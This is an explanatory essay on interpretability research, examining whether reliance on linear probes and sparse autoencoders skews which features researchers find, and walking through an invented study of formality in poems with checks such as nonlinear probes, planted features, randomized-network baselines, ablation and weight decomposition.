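Nobody knows how often researchers follow a failed linear search with a nonlinear one, because nobody has counted the failures and many are probably never published. Some known follow-ups were thorough. Csordás and colleagues found the onion representation after two kinds of linear search had failed, and the first Othello study trained both linear and nonlinear probes.

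Hewitt and Manning published their linear probe for sentence structure in 2019. Lee and colleagues report that White and colleagues tried a nonlinear version two years later and recovered the structure more accurately in several languages. The linear probe had already worked well enough to become influential, so there was no failure to prompt a second search, and a partial success like this may hide more than an outright failure would.

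Researchers also apply different standards of evidence to the two kinds of search. They usually accept a linear probe's success on new data as a find, but they suspect that a successful nonlinear probe has computed the answer itself. There are good reasons for that suspicion, but it can raise the linear share of accepted finds. If researchers in the invented example accepted only a third of the 270 extra finds, the linear share would be 76% instead of 58%, even though they had searched for every feature both ways.

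Researchers never search for some of the ways a model might represent a rule. In his essay on the strong hypothesis, Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program might represent how knights move explicitly, as a stored rule that it looks up. Or it might represent the rule only tacitly, through many separate heuristics that together produce legal knight moves, with no part that stands for the rule. Searching for a "knights move like this" direction assumes an explicit representation, and so does searching for a curve. To understand a tacit one, a researcher would have to ask how the heuristics produce the moves.

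This is the clearest way tools could affect questions as well as answers. Probes are suited to asking where a model represents a concept, and steering to asking what happens when a researcher changes that representation. Neither is well suited to asking how a model does something when no single part of the model represents it. But Smith offers tacit representation as a possibility, and doesn't identify a behavior in a language model that works this way.

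### Using the finds to justify the tools

Lee and colleagues give the best evidence for the fourth premise. They object to papers that justify a linear method by citing results about other layers or unrelated features. A theorem about the last layer, for example, doesn't justify probing a middle layer. They warn that such citations can create an illusion of theoretical support, because papers that may share no finding appear to build on one another.

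Smith similarly wrote in 2024 that the success of linear feature finding had quickly made it the dominant approach in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain networks through their internal parts, and that it was absorbing a large share of the available talent and money. In a later retrospective, he wrote that the strong hypothesis had been extremely widespread and influential, though seldom spelled out. As evidence, he noted that he had expected his readers to recognise the view easily and to be inclined to agree with it.

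Smith's recollection is weak evidence of what other people believed, but Smith also cites published proposals, including one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, to make a model safe by checking every one of its features. That plan depends on something like the strong hypothesis, because otherwise a model could do something dangerous through a mechanism that isn't among the features checked.

The retrospective also counts against the argument. Smith says the strong view has become much less common, and researchers now value sparse autoencoders more as tools for exploration than as a way to find a model's true variables. If discoveries simply reinforced belief, the strong view should have spread as they accumulated, but it declined during a period when use of the phrase tripled in a single year.

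A steady supply of findings may also not be enough to justify a tool. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested popular neuroscience methods on a classic computer chip that engineers understand completely. The methods included disabling parts of the chip, relating the activity of individual parts to what the chip was doing, and summarising that activity in fewer dimensions. These methods produced plausible-looking results, but according to *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single cells, they didn't give a satisfying explanation of how the chip works.

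Jonas and Kording could perform any experiment they liked on the chip, and the methods they tested still didn't explain how it worked. Interpretability researchers can intervene on a network much more freely than neuroscientists can on a brain, but that freedom may not be enough to avoid the same problem. The comparison is limited because engineers designed the chip, while training shapes a network, and it isn't specifically about linear tools. Still, it shows that producing results is a poor test of whether a method explains a system.

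### What linear tools have going for them

Linear tools helped researchers find most of the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, including the weekday circle, the number helix and the character-count curve. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that linear tools keep researchers from seeing nonlinear representations. However, all three of these representations leave linear traces that the tools can detect, while the onion representation left much less of a linear trace.

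Many of the linear features researchers have found have also passed causal tests, including the refusal direction and the "mine" and "yours" directions in a network trained on Othello games. Researchers' familiarity with linear tools doesn't explain why intervening on these directions changes a network's output as predicted on new inputs. In the invented example too, all 450 linear features found were real, and the bias lay in concluding that nearly all features are linear.

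So the argument gives more reason to doubt that the record is complete than that it is correct, although the record is also wrong when a researcher lists seven separate features that are really one, or a pattern that the model never uses. How much the missing features matter depends on how the record is used. A developer who wants to reduce needless refusals can use a refusal direction without knowing the model's other features, but someone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden dangerous feature needs a complete search, or at least an estimate of how much the search misses.

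The paper counts can't show that anyone missed a discovery, because we would expect 447 papers in a year whether the idea was useful or just fashionable. To show that relying on linear tools has done harm, critics need features that a model uses and that another method found but linear tools missed. The onion is the clearest example, but it comes from small networks trained on an artificial task. White and colleagues' probe showed that sentence structure was easier to decode nonlinearly, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it in that form.

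Critics may be right that such examples are scarce because few people look for them, but their argument can't rest on this alone. If they took many nonlinear examples as evidence that networks are nonlinear, and few as evidence that researchers are biased, no result could count against them. Their argument would then be unfalsifiable, like the weak version of the hypothesis.

### Readouts in words

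One way to avoid choosing a label or a direction in advance is to train a language model to take another model's activation as input and describe it in words. The describing model is nonlinear, so it could in principle recognise both French and formal texts even when both are represented along the same line. But it is an extremely flexible probe, so it might work out the description itself. Its training examples also influence what it mentions.

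Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect a model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", in the words of MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

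The lens avoids two of the problems above. It doesn't need labelled examples for each concept, and because it measures effects on outputs, it is less likely to pick out a pattern that the model ignores. Measuring those effects also includes information about the rest of the model, as Chughtai and Bushnaq asked.

But the lens is probably not free of linear assumptions. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many contexts gives a single table, and multiplying an activation by a fixed table is a linear operation. If the lens works this way, as its name and description suggest, it will miss effects that cancel out in the average. Take the model that stores language as distance from zero, and suppose a later layer computes |p|:

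| Text | p | Change in \|p\| when p rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, French | 3 | +0.1 |
| Formal, English | 1 | +0.1 |
| Casual, English | −1 | −0.1 |
| Casual, French | −3 | −0.1 |

The average change is zero, so an averaged lens would show no effect of p on the choice of language, even though the model uses p to choose the language of every text.

A readout in words also has a limited scope. The lens is designed to find what a model could put into words, so it can't be expected to find the rest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this distinction to the one between thoughts that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning and the automatic processing that they can't access. According to MindBlog's summary of the paper, most of a model's processing is of the automatic kind. An internal quantity with no name, such as a step counter, could matter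 to the computation without appearing in the readout.

The choice of what to look for came from outside AI. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the work as inspired by the theory of a global neuronal workspace, which explains conscious access in the brain. They discussed the research with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, over several rounds in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Gigerenzer described tools that suggested theories, but here a theory about brains suggested what to look for in a language model, and the researchers built a tool to find it. Their question goes beyond the familiar one of which direction represents a concept, but it rests on its own assumption that the division between reportable and automatic processing is useful for studying a language model.

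## How a study can test its own assumption of linearity

Researchers can't list the features that a linear method misses in a language model, but they can measure what it misses in cases where they know the answer. They can also check how much of the model's behavior the method's findings fail to explain. In the hypothetical formality study, a linear probe got 94% of new emails right but did no better than chance on poems. Suppose the researchers collect 6,000 poems, half formal and half casual, to find out why. All the numbers are invented.

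The researchers name their model, layers, feature and dataset in advance, as Lee and colleagues recommend. They also write down three results that would together make them give up the linear account for poems. A nonlinear probe would have to beat the best linear one by at least 10 points. Most of the difference in wording between formal and casual poems would have to remain after they removed every direction they had found. Changing the nonlinear reading would also have to change the wording.

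### Probes of increasing flexibility

The researchers fit a linear probe, a quadratic probe and a small neural network to the same 4,800 poems and test them on the same 1,200. A full quadratic probe would need millions of extra weights, so they use a cheaper kind that squares only five readings:

score = w·a + c + s₁(q₁·a)² + … + s₅(q₅·a)².

The researchers fit the directions q and the coefficients s, which adds about 20,000 weights. They try each probe at nine layers, keep the best layer, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. All three probes do best at block 20.

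| Probe | Real labels (invented) | Shuffled labels (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61% | 52% |
| Quadratic | 92% | 52% |
| Small network | 93% | 53% |

Choosing the best layer added only two or three points to the shuffled scores, so it can't explain a gap of 31 points. Measuring how much a probe can memorise about individual words requires a control task rather than shuffling.

Nearly all of the quadratic probe's advantage comes from squaring one dot product, p = q₁·a. Formal poems have p near 3 or −3, and casual ones have p near 1 or −1.

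This check takes little compute because all the probes use the same saved activations. The gap has more than one possible explanation, though. The probe might be comparing two features, x and y, that the model represents separately, as in the example of an email and its reply. In that case p could be x + y, which is far from zero when the features match. But projecting out x + y would leave x − y, which is far from zero when they differ, so a quadratic probe would still work. When the researchers project out p and refit the probes, all three fall to chance, which rules out this explanation. The researchers might also have chosen the wrong label, as the first Othello researchers did. The sign of p doesn't match rhyme, period or length, but some label they haven't tried might fit.

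Finding no gap between linear and nonlinear probes can also mislead, because flexible probes need more data. In Gurnee and Tegmark's study of maps, the neural network probe did worse than the linear one on places in New York City. Such a network can closely imitate a linear probe, so its lower score probably reflects a problem with fitting. To check for this, researchers can refit each probe on half the data. If the neural network probe does better with all the data than with half, they can't yet conclude that the gap is zero.

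### Planted features

A failed search for a feature is more informative if researchers know how often their method misses features that are present. To measure this, they can have a colleague plant 60 features in a small network and give them the network with labelled inputs. The colleague should not reveal how the network represents the features, because anyone who knew that one was represented as a circle would think of predicting the sine and cosine of its angle.

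Training a network to compute a feature doesn't determine the shape of the feature's representation. For example, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network that developed its own encoding of odd sums. To control the shape, a colleague of the researchers fixes the layer that writes each feature and trains only the later layers that read it. The researchers then run their entire method on this network, including the interventions.

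| Planted shape | Found with linear probes (invented) | Found after adding quadratic probes (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circle | 16 of 20, all reported as separate directions | 17 of 20 |
| Distance from zero | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The linear method would usually have missed formality in poems if the model stored it as distance from zero, so the method's failure on poems was no evidence against such a representation.

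Recovery rates could also help estimate how many features the method misses. If the linear method had found one distance-coded feature in a real model, a recovery rate of 5% would suggest that about 20 existed. But recovering one of 20 planted features is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 25%, so the estimate could be as low as 4 or as high as several hundred. A useful estimate requires planting many more features of the shapes that are hardest to find.

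Published tests of sparse autoencoders usually generate activations directly instead of taking them from a network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built each activation by adding up about 20 features from a set of 3,200, each a single direction in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. Since all the features were single directions, studies that report a recovery rate should specify how common the features were as well as their shape.

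In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". None of the types of autoencoder they tried recovered the features perfectly. They present the test as a minimum standard, since a method that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a real model. But because every feature is a direction, the test can't reveal a bias towards directions.

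Curved features, such as the circles and helices that Bhalla and colleagues planted, can reveal such a bias. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) generated four curved surfaces, two with 5 dimensions and two with 10, by passing random noise through small networks, and tested whether autoencoders could recover those dimensions. But such a test covers only the shapes researchers think to include. Few would have planted an onion representation before Csordás and colleagues described one. Success in a small network or on artificial data also doesn't guarantee success in a large model.

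### Untrained networks

A method for finding learned features should not find the same features in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders this way on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so even repeated words got different embeddings.

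To score the autoencoders, a language model described what activated each of 100 hidden units and then used the description to recognise correctly marked tokens. The scores for randomized networks were close to those for trained ones in many settings, especially with the larger models, while the control scored near chance. One unit from a randomized model responded to the token "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", a pattern that is easy to describe but requires no understanding of the text.

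Random layers can preserve structure that is already in the embeddings. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …,

which is another sum with the same coefficients. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that this also happens approximately in networks with nonlinear layers. They could tell trained models apart by measuring how many different tokens activated each unit. In trained models, units responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but in randomized ones they didn't. So the autoencoders may well have found learned features in the trained models, and the usual scores just couldn't show it.

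Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. But in one partly random version, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so that version could still learn a good deal.

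*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found activity that predicted the emotional situations in the photographs, because the researchers hadn't corrected for making many comparisons. The paper recommends fitting the same probe to B randomized networks and computing

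p-value = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

It applies this test to three tasks, with 100 randomized networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In the third task, probes predicted the locations of places from a small Pythia model. They reached an R² of about 0.45 using the embeddings alone, and about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they clearly beat the random ones. Training had therefore added some linear information about location, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

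Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, so the check takes little compute for probes. It takes more for sparse autoencoders, because researchers have to train a new one for each network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours of GPU time per autoencoder.

In the invented study, the researchers fit their probes to 20 randomized copies of the model. The linear probes score 58% to 63% on these copies, so the trained model's 61% could come entirely from the vocabulary of the poems. The quadratic probes score at most 64% on the copies but 92% on the trained model, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Training therefore seems to have created the nonlinear pattern. The researchers could not have discovered that pattern with the baseline alone, because it tests only what they have already found. The trained model may also still use a feature that probes can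 detect in the randomized copies.

### What remains after removal

Researchers can also remove every direction they have found and measure how much of the behavior remains. For formality, the behavior is the average log odds of a formal word over a casual one in formal poems, minus the same average in casual poems. Dividing this difference after removal by the difference before removal gives the share that remains.

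In the invented study, the difference starts at 3.0. The linear search finds eight directions, and the researchers ablate them at every token position after block 20. The difference falls to 2.8, so 93% of the behavior remains. Ablating eight random directions instead lowers the difference to 2.9. The eight directions found by the search therefore explain almost none of the behavior.

A large remainder doesn't prove that the missing part is nonlinear, because the model may hold a second linear copy of the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, although both affect the output. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 reveals its effect. Researchers should therefore set the features they find to different values as well as removing them, and keep searching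 for linear copies until new linear probes do no better on the model than on the randomized networks.

A small remainder can also be misleading, because removing many directions might damage the model in general. Testing the model on unrelated text would show whether it did. The check requires only running the model, but researchers need a behavior they can measure, and that is hard to define for a feature like truth.

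The researchers search for more linear copies and find none. They then ablate p, and the difference falls to 0.3. This ablation alone might have led them to report a single formality direction, because it doesn't distinguish a feature stored in the sign of p from one stored in its size. So they try two more interventions. Adding the same vector to every poem's activations makes the wording more formal on one side of zero and less formal on the other. Tripling p in casual poems, from 1 to 3 or from −1 to −3, makes the wording more formal on both sides.

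This result meets all the conditions they had written down, so they give up the linear account of formality for poems at block 20 of this model. Their result for emails still stands. If the quadratic probe had scored 63% and ablating the eight directions had removed most of the difference, they would have kept the linear account for poems too.

### Decomposing the weights

All of these checks start from activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq recommended using more information about the rest of the model, and parameter decomposition does this by splitting the weights into simpler parts. It writes each weight matrix as

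W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder.

Each component measures the incoming activation along v and writes the result along u. Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two earlier versions of the method. The first selected the most influential components for each input, and the second trained a function to predict which components the model needed.

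*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test of which components the model needs. Removing any combination of the unneeded components should leave the output unchanged, even if an adversary picks the most harmful combination. If two components cancel each other out, removing both might change nothing, but removing only one would change the output, so both count as needed.

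Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 components, with an average of 205 needed at each token. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. With only the needed components, the error was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is about what the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training. This gap shows that the needed components leave out part of what the model does. The decomposition was also only partly robust to the opponent. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the predictions diverged from the original ones by 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 160 steps by 25.3. However, the researchers don't think complete robustness would be desirable.

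*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. In a task like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern that helps the model choose the right name. Some mechanisms still seemed to need a finer decomposition. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the method requires a new round of training for each model.

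Each component still takes a linear reading because weight matrices are linear, which assumes nothing about features. The difficulty is in interpreting the components. Suppose a later layer of the invented model computes the absolute value of p with two neurons, one for each sign. One component could supply both neurons by measuring p and writing it to them with opposite signs. A researcher who found this component could easily mistake p for an ordinary linear feature unless they followed it through both neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues saw hints of something similar in some decompositions, where a component seemed to take part in one computation when its reading was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty to encourage such components to split.
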